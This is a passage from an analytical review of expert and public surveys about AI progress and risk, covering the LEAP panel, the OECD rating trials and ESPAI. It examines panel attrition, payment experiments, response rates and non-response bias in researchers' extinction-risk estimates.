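The panel has four groups of experts, so its results could depend on how many of each joined. Policy researchers make up 35% of the panel and economists 20%. The institute gives each group a quarter of the weight in its main figures, although there is no particular reason to weight them equally. Economists' opinions on a mathematics benchmark therefore count as much as computer scientists'. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the groups' forecasts, few of which were statistically significant, so the choice of weights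 seems to have mattered little.

The institute recruited both comparison groups from people who had already shown they would do this kind of work. It invited 67 superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc., which keeps a list of them, and 60 took part. For the public group, it wrote to about 2,600 people who had been especially diligent in its earlier studies, some of which had lasted several weeks. It later made extra efforts to recruit Republicans over 50 and people without a college degree, whom the first round had missed. This brought the 1,400 who took part closer to the American population in age, education and politics, but they are probably more patient with long questionnaires than most Americans.

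### Keeping the panel together

The main danger for a standing panel is the gradual loss of members. Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but by only 4% between the second and third. The later losses ranged from 1.7% among economists to 7.2% among policy researchers. This pattern makes sense because people who find the task too long leave after trying it once, and those who remain know what they have agreed to.

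The published counts for the second wave do not fit the 23% figure. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025. A 23% fall to 277 would mean that about 360 experts completed the first wave, but only 339 completed any of the first three. If 277 is right, the fall was at most 18%. The institute may have included partly finished surveys in one count but not the other.

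Later participation is harder to track. The Forecasting Research Institute could compare answers from the first and eighth waves for 264 panellists. Even if these included all 60 superforecasters, at least 204 of the original 339 experts (60%) were still taking part after about nine months. The true share is probably higher, because some of the 339 had missed the first wave. The panel has continued since then, and the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports on the tenth wave.

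A panel can appear to have a high response rate if its operators ignore the members who have left, as NORC's *Response Rate Transparency in U.S. Probability Household Panels* (2024) warns about panels of the general public. NORC, a survey organisation, runs a panel that competes with those it criticises, but the arithmetic is sound. Suppose that 10% of the people invited join a panel, 70% of them are still members a year later, and 90% of those members answer the latest survey. The organisers could truthfully report that 90% of the panel responded, even though only 6.3% of the people originally invited did (0.1 × 0.7 × 0.9).

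A panel is also expensive to set up. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended $1,071,000 over two years to help create LEAP. That is about $3,200 for each of the first 339 experts, though the money also supported the rest of the project and was not its only funding.

### Experts who are hard to reach

People who work at AI companies are hard to recruit by any of these methods. Of the 1,640 industry staff on LEAP's list, 57 (3.5%) completed a survey, compared with about 8.5% of both computer scientists and economists and 11% of policy researchers. These counts add up to only 280 panellists, presumably because they leave out people who joined through referrals. The true shares may therefore be somewhat higher, but the gap between industry and the other groups is still large.

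Recruiting experts from AI companies is difficult partly because it is hard to find out who works there. The institute wanted to invite 550 technical staff from heavily funded AI companies but could identify only 370, because the business database it used had no contact details for several of the largest firms. Many of those who are invited also have reasons to refuse. Baret and colleagues found that industry experts often felt uncomfortable rating AI because they were bound by business secrecy, and the researchers suspected that persuading them would require larger payments.

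Secrecy can limit experts' answers even after they join a panel. Several LEAP panellists skip questions on which they have inside information. They are right to do so, since an engineer who has seen an unreleased model's test results should not reveal them through a forecast. But the panel then loses some of its best-informed answers on the questions where private knowledge would help most. Only 20 of the 339 experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so few others on the panel could supply that knowledge.

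Robotics specialists may be underrepresented from the start, in the list of people invited. The six venues ESPAI draws on accept robotics papers, but none is devoted to the field, even though the survey asks about physical tasks such as folding laundry and wiring a house. Murphy and colleagues searched more than 40 research topics to find LEAP's most-cited computer scientists. The topics included forecasting solar radiation and prospecting for minerals, but none had robotics in its name. Some robotics researchers will have entered through other topics, such as reinforcement learning, or through companies such as the driverless-car firm Waymo. Even so, the panel that received a later LEAP wave on robotics had not been recruited with that subject in mind.

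The OECD had a similar problem when it asked experts to rate occupational tasks. All its experts had a general idea of how well AI could read, but only some had the specialised knowledge needed to judge physical work. A large, distinguished panel can still contain very few people who know the answer to a particular question.

### Knowledge of AI and skill in forecasting

The value of AI expertise depends on whether the organisers want an assessment or a forecast. Assessing what current systems can do requires knowing the technical literature, and a general talent for prediction cannot replace that knowledge. Baret and colleagues therefore had good reason to look for computer scientists.

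The case is weaker for forecasts, and Grace and colleagues cite research in which subject specialists predicted poorly. Someone who trains models every day knows which techniques are working, but forecasting also takes habits such as checking how often similar predictions have come true. Grace and colleagues still think AI researchers are among the people best placed to guess, given their familiarity with the technology and the pace of its past progress. They recommend using those guesses alongside other evidence, including the views of forecasting specialists.

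LEAP asks superforecasters and AI experts the same questions, so their forecasts can be compared. In the first three waves the two groups largely agreed, though superforecasters expected slightly less progress. Forecasting skill and knowledge of AI may lead to similar conclusions, or both groups may have relied on the same public information, since the Forecasting Research Institute gives everyone background material and past figures with each question. Agreement does not show that either group is right, but in an earlier tournament the institute found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate on questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

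Effort may also explain some apparent forecasting skill. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each LEAP survey, compared with 44 minutes for the median expert and 29 for the median member of the public. Superforecasters also wrote more than 100 words in 47% of their explanations, while experts did so in 25%. An expert who spent twice as long might forecast better without knowing more about AI.

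Murphy and colleagues plan to identify the panel's most accurate forecasters from their records on short-term questions, then look at what those people expect in the long run. This would define experts by their past accuracy, whatever their publications or job. The plan assumes that people who predict next year's benchmark scores well will also be better at predicting what AI can do in 2040, and nobody can test that yet.

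## Payment and other rewards for taking part

Some organisers pay the experts who rate AI or forecast its progress, while others offer a prize draw, co-authorship, a mention in the acknowledgements, or nothing. The effects of these rewards are hard to judge by comparing surveys, because organisers also differ in whom they invite and how much work they ask for. The OECD and AI Impacts have each avoided this problem by offering different rewards to randomly chosen groups within a single survey.

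### The OECD experiment

The OECD tested rewards in its 2022 trial with science questions from PISA. Baret and colleagues randomly divided the 44 experienced computer scientists who had replied to the first email into four groups of 11. In the second email, they offered one group €800, another co-authorship of a future report, another both, and the last nothing. They offered all 19 graduate students €250, so there was no unpaid group of students for comparison.

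Eighteen of the 44 experts finished the survey. More than half of those offered only money did so, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship. The completion rate was highest in the group offered both rewards and low in the group offered nothing. Baret and colleagues conclude that money clearly matters most.

The groups were very small for such a firm conclusion. In a group of 11, "more than half" means at least six people and "less than one in five" means at most two. If exactly six and two finished, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about 18% of the time if money and co-authorship worked equally well (Fisher's exact test). Researchers would not normally treat that as reliable evidence of a difference.

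A stronger comparison is between the 22 experts who were offered money, with or without co-authorship, and the 22 who were not. At least six people finished in the money-only group. More finished in the group offered both rewards, so that group had at least seven. Together, at least 13 of the 22 experts offered money finished, which leaves at most five of the other 22. A gap of 13 to five or wider would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, and any other split that fits the published description would be even less likely.

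Money therefore probably did help, but the experiment gives only an imprecise estimate of how much. The completion rates were 59% (13 finishers) and 23% (five finishers), a difference of 36 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 60 points.

There is much less evidence that co-authorship helped. If 13 paid and five unpaid experts finished, the most natural split is seven with both rewards, six with money only, two with co-authorship only and three with nothing. Nine of 22 experts would then have finished whether or not they were offered co-authorship, and perhaps only one more would have finished with both rewards than with money alone. Even a difference of nine finishers against six would be unremarkable, since chance would produce a gap that wide more than a third of the time.

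One possible reason is that the co-authorship on offer was not worth much. The OECD's chapter on the education tests has 39 authors, 37 of them from outside the organisation. Being one of so many authors adds little to a professor's publication record, and a policy report may count for less in computer science than a conference paper. Experts might respond differently to an offer to co-write a paper for a leading AI venue with a smaller group.

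The experiment also measured only whether people who had already shown interest went on to finish, so it cannot show whether money makes experts more willing to reply to a first email. Of the 170 experienced experts the OECD contacted, 126 never replied, so they never learned of the reward. If the OECD had offered money to all 44 who did reply and 59% of them had finished, it would have gained about eight more responses, for a total of 26, or 15% of the people it contacted. For the reward to influence the 126 who never replied, the OECD would have had to mention the €800 in its first email.

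The graduate students, who were paid €250, finished more often than the experienced experts, who were paid €800. This doesn't show that €250 is enough, because that sum is probably worth more to a student than €800 is to a professor, and students may also find it harder to refuse a request passed on by a senior academic.

### What experts say about their motives

At the end of the survey, the OECD asked respondents to rate four possible reasons for taking part. They rated interest in the assessment and its test questions as the strongest, and the chance of co-authorship as the weakest. The conclusion that money matters most comes from a different comparison, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict.

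All 44 people in the experiment had already expressed interest, which may well explain why they replied when 126 others did not. But random assignment should have spread interest fairly evenly across the four groups, so differences in interest cannot easily explain why the paid groups finished more often. An expert may need to be interested to consider the survey, and also need the €800 to justify finishing it in a busy week.

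The question about motives also went only to people who reached the end, so those who gave up because the pay was too low, or because there was none, could not say so. Half of the experienced experts were not offered co-authorship, which would lower its rating however attractive it was to the rest. Some respondents may have been reluctant to tell an international organisation that they took part for the money. For an organiser deciding what to offer, the difference in completion rates is better evidence than the stated motives.

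### The paid and unpaid pilot for ESPAI

The pilot for the 2023 ESPAI tested payment on far more people. AI Impacts put its list of email addresses in random order, then assigned the first 1,003 to a paid group and the next 1,003 to an unpaid one. People in the paid group could choose $50 or an equivalent donation to charity. Both groups received a reminder two days after the invitation.

Grace and colleagues report that after four days the paid group had "substantially higher response rates", so they offered the reward to everyone, including the unpaid pilot group. They give neither rate. The effect was probably real, because groups of about 1,000 are large enough to detect a difference of around three percentage points when roughly a tenth of people respond. But the reader cannot tell whether payment raised the response by a quarter or doubled it, which a future organiser would need to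 know to decide whether $50 is worth paying.

The invitation in this pilot mentioned the reward, unlike the OECD's first email. The pilot therefore measured whether offering money makes people more likely to respond at all, which the OECD's experiment could not do.

The experiment ended when the unpaid group was offered payment, before most of the reminders had been sent. Reminders make a large difference. AI Impacts recalls that response rates in 2022 were 8–9% at an early stage and about 17% after several reminders. If payment mainly makes people answer sooner, the unpaid group might have caught up by the end of the survey, but if it persuades people who would otherwise never answer, the gap would have remained. Telling these effects apart would have required a group that stayed unpaid through every reminder.

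Grace and colleagues also lost a way to check whether payment changes which opinions a survey collects. They paid people partly because they expected money to attract researchers with any view of AI, including those with no particular interest in its future. If they had followed an unpaid group to the end, they could have compared its forecasts with those of the paid group. They could still compare the answers from the first four days, but at a response rate of 8%, for example, the unpaid group would have included only about 80 respondents, each of whom saw only some of the questions.

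Such a group would also have helped to show whether paid respondents answer less carefully. In the 2023 survey, 196 people (7%) gave at least one set of answers in which an event was less likely to have happened by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Some may have rushed to collect the $50, while others may have misread the question or been unused to probabilities, and nobody can tell how much payment contributed without a comparison group.

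Extending the offer was reasonable because the researchers wanted as many responses as possible, and because it is awkward to pay some people and not others for the same work, especially if they share an office. But keeping one group unpaid would have lost few responses. If that group's response rate had been 10% instead of 15%, the survey would have lost about 50 of its 2,778 responses and saved up to $7,500 in rewards.

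### Prize draws, acknowledgements and payment in advance

A prize draw is cheaper to administer than thousands of separate payments. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML the year before, and they reported the forecasts in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which covers a different part of the same survey, reports that one respondent in ten would receive a $250 gift card. The expected reward was therefore $25 per respondent, for a survey that took a median of 17.4 minutes.

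The survey received 524 responses. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 3,030 people were contacted, which gives a response rate of 17%, while Zhang and colleagues count 2,652 authors, which gives 20%. Both rates are slightly higher than the 15% that ESPAI achieved in 2023 with a guaranteed $50. This is only weak evidence in favour of prize draws, because ESPAI contacted authors from four additional venues and ran four years later, when AI researchers may have been receiving many more such requests.

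The 2019 respondents were also more likely to leave the main questions unanswered. Zhang and colleagues excluded 214 of the 524 for not answering the forecasting questions and another 14 for unusable answers, leaving 296. In ESPAI, about 95% of respondents reached the end. A guaranteed payment may encourage people to finish, but a technical error had also removed some questions from part of the 2019 survey, and some people may have ignored the corrected version sent five months later.

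General research on survey incentives consists largely of randomised trials in postal surveys of the public. Their most consistent finding is that money enclosed with the invitation raises response more than money promised for completing the survey, even if the enclosed amount is small. Guaranteed payments also tend to raise response more than prize draws. Trials with doctors, who are busy and well paid, have had broadly similar results. The usual explanation for the advantage of paying in advance is that people feel they should return a favour, whereas people promised a payment are prompted to consider whether the rate is good enough.

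The OECD, ESPAI and the 2019 survey all promised rewards for responding. ESPAI could have paid in advance instead at little extra cost, since the roughly $100,000 it spent on rewards would have covered a little over $5 for each of its 18,459 working addresses. But the finding on advance payment by post may not carry over to email. A banknote in an envelope is obviously real, while an unexpected gift card from an unfamiliar sender looks like a common type of fraud. A randomised pilot would be needed to find out.

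Some surveys offer only recognition. *From Insights to Actions* (2024), a survey of the influence of research into how language models work, had 138 respondents and offered to thank them in the paper by name or under an alias. ESPAI combined this with payment, and its 2023 paper lists many hundreds of participants who agreed to be named. Acknowledgements cost nothing, but naming people reveals that they took part, so the offer may not appeal to those whose employers are secretive. Neither survey tested whether the offer made any difference.

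Rewards are difficult to compare across the wider literature because published accounts often leave out the details. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a review of surveys used in AI research and governance, found four papers that mentioned paying participants but did not give the amount or did not explain whether it met the local minimum wage. According to the review, this makes it hard to understand how payment could have affected the results.

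### The cost of a response

ESPAI offered respondents $50, which was generous for a survey that Grace and colleagues estimate took a median of 16 minutes. That comes to almost $190 an hour. Paying all 2,778 respondents would have cost about $139,000, but AI Impacts gives a rough figure of $100,000, or $50 each for about 2,000 people. This suggests that many respondents did not claim the money or could not receive it.

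The payments were hard to send. Grace complains about having to pay 2,000 people "across lots of countries and banking situations". The researchers used an outside payment company, which refused to pay some participants. In some countries, respondents could only choose a charitable donation. The $50 was therefore a weaker incentive in some countries than in others, which could have affected who responded.

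The table compares the cost of rewards in the three surveys, excluding staff time and payment fees. The OECD's cost is a range because it depends on how many of the 18 experts who finished had been offered money. It assumes that only those who finished were paid.

| Survey | Reward | Responses | Rewards per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD science trial, 2022 | €800 for half of the experienced experts, €250 for students | 33 | €430–€550 |
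| ESPAI, 2023 | $50 or a donation | 2,778 | $36–$50 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | One-in-ten chance of $250 | 524 | $25 |

The differences partly reflect the amount of work. The OECD asked people to rate AI on a long series of test questions, while the other two surveys took about 15 minutes. The quality of the responses matters too. The 2019 survey cost about $44 for each of the 296 people whose forecasts Zhang and colleagues could use, which is close to ESPAI's figure.

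These averages understate what it costs to obtain an additional response, because organisers also pay people who would have answered for nothing. Let *c* be the payment, *r₁* the response rate with payment and *r₀* the rate without it. The cost of each additional response is

*c* × *r₁* / (*r₁* − *r₀*).

In the OECD experiment, if 13 of 22 experts finished with the offer of money and five of 22 without it, the OECD paid 13 × €800 = €10,400 and gained eight responses. Each extra response therefore cost €1,300, well above the €800 paid to each expert. For ESPAI, the cost of each extra response depends on the missing pilot results. If 15% respond with payment and 10% would respond without it, each extra response costs $150. If 13% would respond without payment, the cost rises to $375.

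A standing panel incurs this expense with every survey. LEAP's median expert spends 44 minutes on each one, and Murphy and colleagues report that the panel wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation over the first three. At ESPAI's hourly rate, 44 minutes would be worth about $138. Paying that to the 277 experts who answered the second wave would cost $38,000 a month, or over $900,000 in two years, which is most of Open Philanthropy's two-year grant for the whole project. Few organisers could afford that much time at ESPAI's rate, so a monthly panel depends heavily on its members finding the work worthwhile.

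The OECD faced a similar difficulty on a smaller scale. It hoped to update its measures of AI every two to five years, but Baret and colleagues doubted that it could recruit and pay a large group of experts each time. The project moved towards benchmarks partly because of this expense.

### Paying fewer people more

An organiser with $100,000 could choose 4,000 researchers at random and offer each $100, instead of offering $50 to everyone on a long list. If a quarter responded, the survey would have 1,000 responses and the rewards would cost the same as ESPAI's in 2023. The organiser would bother far fewer people and could spend more time on each, for instance by correcting failed addresses or writing personally to those who had not replied.

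A smaller survey would be less precise, but for many questions the difference would hardly matter. When about half of respondents hold an opinion, the margin of error from random sampling is about two percentage points with 2,778 responses and three with 1,000. If a higher response rate made the results even slightly more representative, that could easily outweigh the loss of precision.

The loss would be more serious for detailed questions. ESPAI asks about 39 tasks, and each respondent sees only four. In 2023 that produced around 250 estimates for each task. With 1,000 respondents, each task would get about 90, so the organisers would have to drop some tasks or accept much rougher forecasts.

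It is also uncertain whether $100 would persuade many more people than $50. A researcher who turns down almost $190 an hour probably has too little time or interest, and doubling the rate might not change that. Flat payments have less effect on people with high salaries, including many of the industry researchers whom surveys already struggle to recruit. A very large sum from an unfamiliar organisation might make people suspicious. If the response rate stayed at 15%, the 4,000 invitations would produce only 600 responses.

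It would be safer to test a higher payment within an ordinary survey. AI Impacts suggests paying some respondents much more than $50 and measuring the effect. Suppose it offered $200 to 1,000 randomly chosen researchers and $50 to the rest, and the response rates were 30% and 15%. If anyone willing to answer for $50 would also answer for $200, half of the respondents offered $200 would be people who would not have answered for $50.

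This would let the researchers estimate the opinions of people the usual survey misses. Suppose 40% of the $50 group expected robots to fold laundry well by 2030, but only 35% of the $200 group did. Since the $200 group is an even mixture of the two kinds of respondent, 30% of the additional people must have expected it, because the average of 40% and 30% is 35%.

But with only 300 respondents in the $200 group, that 30% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 percentage points, too wide to be sure that the additional people differed at all. The extra group would cost $60,000 in rewards, more than half of what ESPAI spent on everyone in 2023, and 70% of the people offered $200 would still not have answered.

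## Response rates and bias from those who do not answer

A response rate is the share of people invited who answer, so it depends on whom the organisers count as invited. The 18 experienced experts who finished the OECD's science trial made up 41% of the 44 who replied to the first email, but only 11% of the 170 whom the project team approached. The 41% is a completion rate, and organisers can use it to estimate how many interested people will drop out of a long questionnaire. A reader judging whether the 18 are typical of AI experts needs the 11%, because those who never replied may have held different views.

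The number of responses also depends on what counts as a response. The 2023 ESPAI had 18,459 working email addresses. From these, 3,270 people (18%) opened the survey, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question and 2,650 (14%) finished. Grace and colleagues report a response rate of 17% for 2022, but only 73% of those respondents finished, which is about 12% of the people contacted. The response rate fell between the two editions, while the share of contacted people who finished rose.

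The table compares these rates with those of other surveys of AI researchers. The last column uses the same denominator as the response rate.

| Survey | Responses | Denominator | Response rate | Finished or usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 352 | 1,634 authors contacted | 22% | not given |
| ESPAI 2022 | 738 | authors contacted | 17% | 12% finished |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 | 18,459 working addresses | 15% | 14% finished |
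| ESPAI 2024 | 1,580 | "tens of thousands" | roughly 8% or less | not given |
| Zhang and colleagues 2019, new contacts | 524 | 2,652 authors contacted | 20% | 11% used in forecasts |
| Zhang and colleagues 2019, people from ESPAI 2016 | 84 | 352 earlier respondents | 24% | 14% matched to earlier answers |
| Michael and colleagues 2022 | 327 | 6,323 in the target population | 5% | not given |
| O'Donovan and colleagues 2025 | about 4,250 | people contacted | 4% | see below |

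*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 figures. The 2024 rate is an estimate. AI Impacts mentions in passing that tens of thousands of people could have explained why they were not taking part. If AI Impacts wrote to at least 20,000 people, 1,580 responses would be a rate of about 8% or less, roughly half the 2023 rate. Excluding failed addresses would raise the rate somewhat.

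The highest rate in the table, 24%, is also the most misleading. Zhang and colleagues wrote to the 352 people who had answered in 2016, and 84 replied. But the 2016 survey had contacted 1,634 authors, so the 84 make up only 5% of the original list. The 49 whose answers the researchers could match across the two surveys make up 3%.

Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers who publish on computational linguistics. Their respondents made up 5% of everyone they hoped to describe, including any who never received an invitation. The comparable figure for ESPAI in 2023, based on all the names collected from the six venues, is about 13%.

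The 4% response rate for O'Donovan and colleagues' 2025 survey comes from AI Impacts, which runs a competing survey. AI Impacts describes the 2025 survey as 53% larger than the 2023 ESPAI, which implies about 4,250 responses and more than 100,000 people contacted. It objects to the low response rate and found no reported effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. It also complains that the researchers chose whom to survey without a transparent rule and apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. If the 4% includes the excluded surveys, the usable rate is about 3%. If it leaves them out, about 5% of the people contacted completed the survey.

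ESPAI's 15% response rate is not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis by Hamilton that found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys and gave an expected rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. They also cite a survey of life scientists with a response rate of 15.7%. But these comparisons cannot show that ESPAI's answers are representative, since a typical survey may be biased too.

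### How non-response causes bias

Let *r* be the share of people who answer, *R* the average answer among them, and *N* the average that the others would have given. The average for everyone is *rR* + (1 − *r*)*N*. Subtracting this from *R* gives the error in the survey's average:

bias = (1 − *r*) × (*R* − *N*).

Suppose 15% of researchers answer a survey and on average give a 60% chance that AI will be able to do some task by 2035. If the other 85% would have averaged 40%, the true average is 0.15 × 60 + 0.85 × 40 = 43%. The survey overstates it by 17 percentage points, which is the share who did not answer (0.85) times the difference between the two groups' averages (20 points).

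If the two groups still differed by 20 points, the error would be 19 points at a response rate of 4% and 10 points at 50%. The lower response rate therefore does not in itself make O'Donovan and colleagues' survey much worse than ESPAI. The difference in opinion between respondents and non-respondents matters far more. If it were only 2 points, ESPAI's error at a 15% response rate would be 1.7 points, while a survey with a 60% response rate and a 20-point difference would have an error of 8 points.

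Organisers know the response rate but not the average answer that non-respondents would have given. That average will differ from the respondents' average only if people's reasons for answering are related to their opinions. A researcher who misses the invitation because of a grant deadline probably has much the same views as one who sees it, but someone who deletes it because speculation about AI seems foolish probably has different views. For the same reason, a higher response rate can make the results worse, for example if extra reminders mainly persuade people who were already enthusiastic about AI.

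Research on opinion polls supports this distinction between a low response rate and a biased result. Visser, Krosnick and colleagues (1996) found in *Mail Surveys for Election Forecasting?* that Ohio postal surveys with response rates around 20% predicted elections better than telephone surveys with rates of 60% or more. Holbrook, Krosnick and Pfent (2007) compared 81 American telephone surveys with response rates from 5% to 54%. Those with low rates matched the population's age, sex and other characteristics only slightly less well.

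These studies show that a survey with a low response rate can still be accurate, but they are only indirect evidence about surveys of AI researchers. Pollsters can measure their error against the election result. ESPAI's results can't be checked this way because nobody has collected the opinions of all AI researchers.

### Skipped questions and questions not shown

People who take part in a survey can still skip questions. If those who skip a question would have answered it differently, the same formula applies, with *r* now the share of people shown the question who answered it.

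In 2023, ESPAI randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Of the 2,778 respondents, 655 answered a version limited to the next 100 years, 1,321 answered one with no time limit, and 661 answered one about humans being unable to control AI. In total, 2,637 people, or 95% of respondents, answered one of the three. Critics sometimes mistake this design for non-response, because the count for the 100-year version alone makes it look as if three-quarters of respondents refused to answer.

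Randomly withholding a question from some respondents makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because those who see the question are a random sample of all respondents. Respondents can still differ from the researchers who never opened the survey.

In 2023, on average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. The lowest figure was 90%, for a question about how many years it would be until AI could fully automate the job of AI researcher. Everyone who reached the question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence answered it, probably because the software required an answer to continue.

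### Whether worried researchers answer more often

The main dispute about non-response in ESPAI concerns its results on risk. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Critics suspect that researchers who worry about such outcomes are more willing to take the survey, which would make the profession look more worried than it is.

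A fairly small difference between the people who answered and those who did not would be enough to change this median. About 58% of the 2,704 people who answered the question gave a probability of at least 5%. The median for everyone with a working address would be at least 5% only if about 49% or more of those who did not answer would also have given at least 5%. If only 45% of them would have, the median would be below 5%.

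Some conclusions hold whether or not respondents resemble the people who did not answer. The 58% amounts to about 1,560 researchers, who would make up 8% of all the working addresses even if nobody else on the list agreed with them. That is enough to support Grace's point that some people who work in AI are worried. If everyone who did not answer agreed with them, the share would be 94%. We can learn almost nothing about the typical researcher from a range of 8% to 94%, so any claim about the median depends on evidence that respondents resemble the rest.

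AI Impacts points first to its vague invitation, which did not mention extinction or any other risk. However, the emails named some of the organisers and their institutions and linked to earlier editions, so a curious or well-informed recipient could have guessed that the survey covered risk. In 2022, AI Impacts tried different combinations of logos, including those of organisations known for their concern about AI risk, and early response rates were similar for each. AI Impacts admits that this was not a careful experiment, because it changed other parts of the invitation at the same time.

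A vaguely worded invitation also cannot stop people from deciding whether to answer based on their interest in the stated subject. Researchers impressed by recent progress may be more likely to open a survey on the future of AI progress, and they may also expect human-level AI sooner. The invitation therefore protects against bias better in the answers about risk than in the forecast dates.

AI Impacts also argues that few people left after seeing the questions. Of those who answered anything in 2023, 95% reached the end. Even if the other 5% were the least worried of all, the median answer would still be 5%, because many people gave exactly that figure. People dropping out midway therefore cannot explain the result.

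It does not rule out people leaving before they answered anything, as 492 did. They could see at most the first three pages. Only the third mentioned extinction, and many had probably left before reaching it. But if all 492 would have given less than 5%, adding them would reduce the share giving at least 5% from 58% to 49%, just enough to bring the median below 5%. That assumption is extreme, since many must have left simply because they were busy.

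AI Impacts also infers from the high completion rate that few people declined the survey because they expected questions about risk. This evidence is weaker, because a respondent who has spent ten minutes on a survey and expects $50 for it has good reason to put up with an unwelcome question, while someone reading the invitation loses nothing by deleting it.

The 95% also applies only to 2023. In 2022, 27% of respondents did not finish, and only 559 of the 738 answered the question about long-run effects. Of those who answered, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, compared with 38% in 2023. Unworried people may have dropped out more often in 2022, but the difference could also reflect a change of opinion or the four venues added in 2023.

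The best evidence against the critics comes from respondents who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents, and they are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote a cause. Only 10.3% of respondents had thought about the subject "a great deal", a figure AI Impacts treats as a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety. Even if all of these respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%, 53% of the remaining respondents did so too.

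Committed AI safety researchers in the sample therefore cannot explain the median by themselves. Respondents who had thought more about the subject were somewhat more worried, giving a median probability of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, so having too many of them in the sample would raise the results a little.

One table in the paper, which shows a much larger difference, contains an error. It reports that 71% of people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. It also reports that only 41% of the first group gave extremely good outcomes more than a 10% chance. But elsewhere in the paper that group's median for extremely good outcomes is 15%, so at least half of them gave more than 10%.

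Looking only at respondents who had thought little about the subject also has a limit, because it still compares respondents only with each other. Among researchers who have barely considered the subject, those who feel vaguely uneasy about AI may be more likely to answer than those who find the idea silly. This approach also doesn't account for researchers who have thought about AI risk, dismissed it and decided to ignore surveys about it.

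### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women responded at 66% of the base rate, or about 10% of the time compared with 15% overall. People working in industry responded at 61% of the base rate, people with at least 1,000 citations at 69%, and people in Asia, which AI Impacts describes as those who did their undergraduate degree there, at 84%. The published versions of the paper differ on whether the 61% and 66% compare each group with the base rate or with its share of non-respondents, but both calculations give similar results.

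These differences matter only if the groups also hold different opinions. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they make up about a tenth of the researchers. If they are 10% of the population but 7% of respondents, and their average answer differs from men's by ten points, the overall average would be off by only 0.3 points.

The shortage of respondents from Asia has a larger effect, but it does not support the critics. People who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than others did, and they gave a median 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for others. They made about 39% of the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence from people whose region was known. If they answered at 84% of the base rate, their true share would be about 46%. Correcting for this would make the forecast date roughly 0.8 years earlier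 (0.07 × 11) and slightly raise the estimates of risk.

Senior researchers are underrepresented across surveys. In 2016, respondents averaged 2,740 citations and 8.6 years in the field, while non-respondents averaged 4,528 and 11.1. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that respondents had a lower h-index, a measure of how much and how widely cited a researcher's work is, and were more likely to work in universities. Whether this affects the results on risk depends on how one measures seniority. In 2023, 59% of respondents with at least 1,000 citations gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more, about the same as everyone else. But among those who had spent at least 20 years in their current field, only 48% did, so their median was below 5%. Such researchers are a small part of the population, so adding more of them would probably not change the overall median much.

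Such comparisons can rule out a large bias due to the characteristics the researchers measured, but they cannot detect a bias due to opinion itself. Two men of the same age at the same university may disagree completely about AI, and researchers cannot tell from public records if only the worried one answered.

AI Impacts made one small attempt to ask people why they did not want to take part, by including a link in the 2024 invitation where they could explain. Twelve people used it, and two objected to what they thought such surveys lead to, namely calls to slow AI down and attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones. AI Impacts suggests that such objections might account for about 10% of non-respondents, but thinks this unlikely. Suppose the 10% figure is correct, all of these objectors would give extremely bad outcomes a probability below 5%, and the other non-respondents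 resemble those who answered. About 53% of all researchers would then give at least 5%, and the median would not change. With only 12 replies, however, the true proportion of such objectors could be much higher or lower.

A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues gives more reason for doubt. They sampled authors from the same two venues as ESPAI's 2016 and 2022 surveys, and asked them to divide their probability among the same five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 2%, compared with 5% in ESPAI's 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Some of the difference may be because Zhang and colleagues gave most respondents a less demanding definition of human-level machine intelligence. Different kinds of people may also have chosen to answer. ESPAI's median has stayed the same while its response rate has fallen from 22% to 15%, but this doesn't rule out bias,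 because the median could also stay the same if the same kinds of people declined each time.

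## Wording questions about what AI can do now

Experts' answers are hard to compare if the experts understood the question differently, even if everyone invited responds. Even a simple-looking question such as "Can AI answer this test question?" requires an expert to settle several points before giving a rating. The table gives a generous and a strict reading of each point. An expert who chooses the generous readings will usually give a higher rating than an equally well-informed colleague who chooses the strict ones.

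| Point to settle | Generous reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Which system counts? | One that a team could build with known techniques | One that exists today |
| How many systems? | A separate one for each type of question | One for the whole test |
| What must it do? | Answer this question | Answer any question that takes the same skill |
| At what cost? | Any | No more than a buyer would pay |
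| How reliably? | More often than not | Almost every time |
| In what form? | Converted to suit a machine | Exactly as a person sees it |

### One question under two readings

Suppose a numeracy test includes a van-hire leaflet with a table listing the daily price for each of three sizes of van and a charge per kilometre. Test-takers have to work out the cost of hiring the medium van for three days and driving 250 kilometres. In 2021, two experts rate whether AI could do this.

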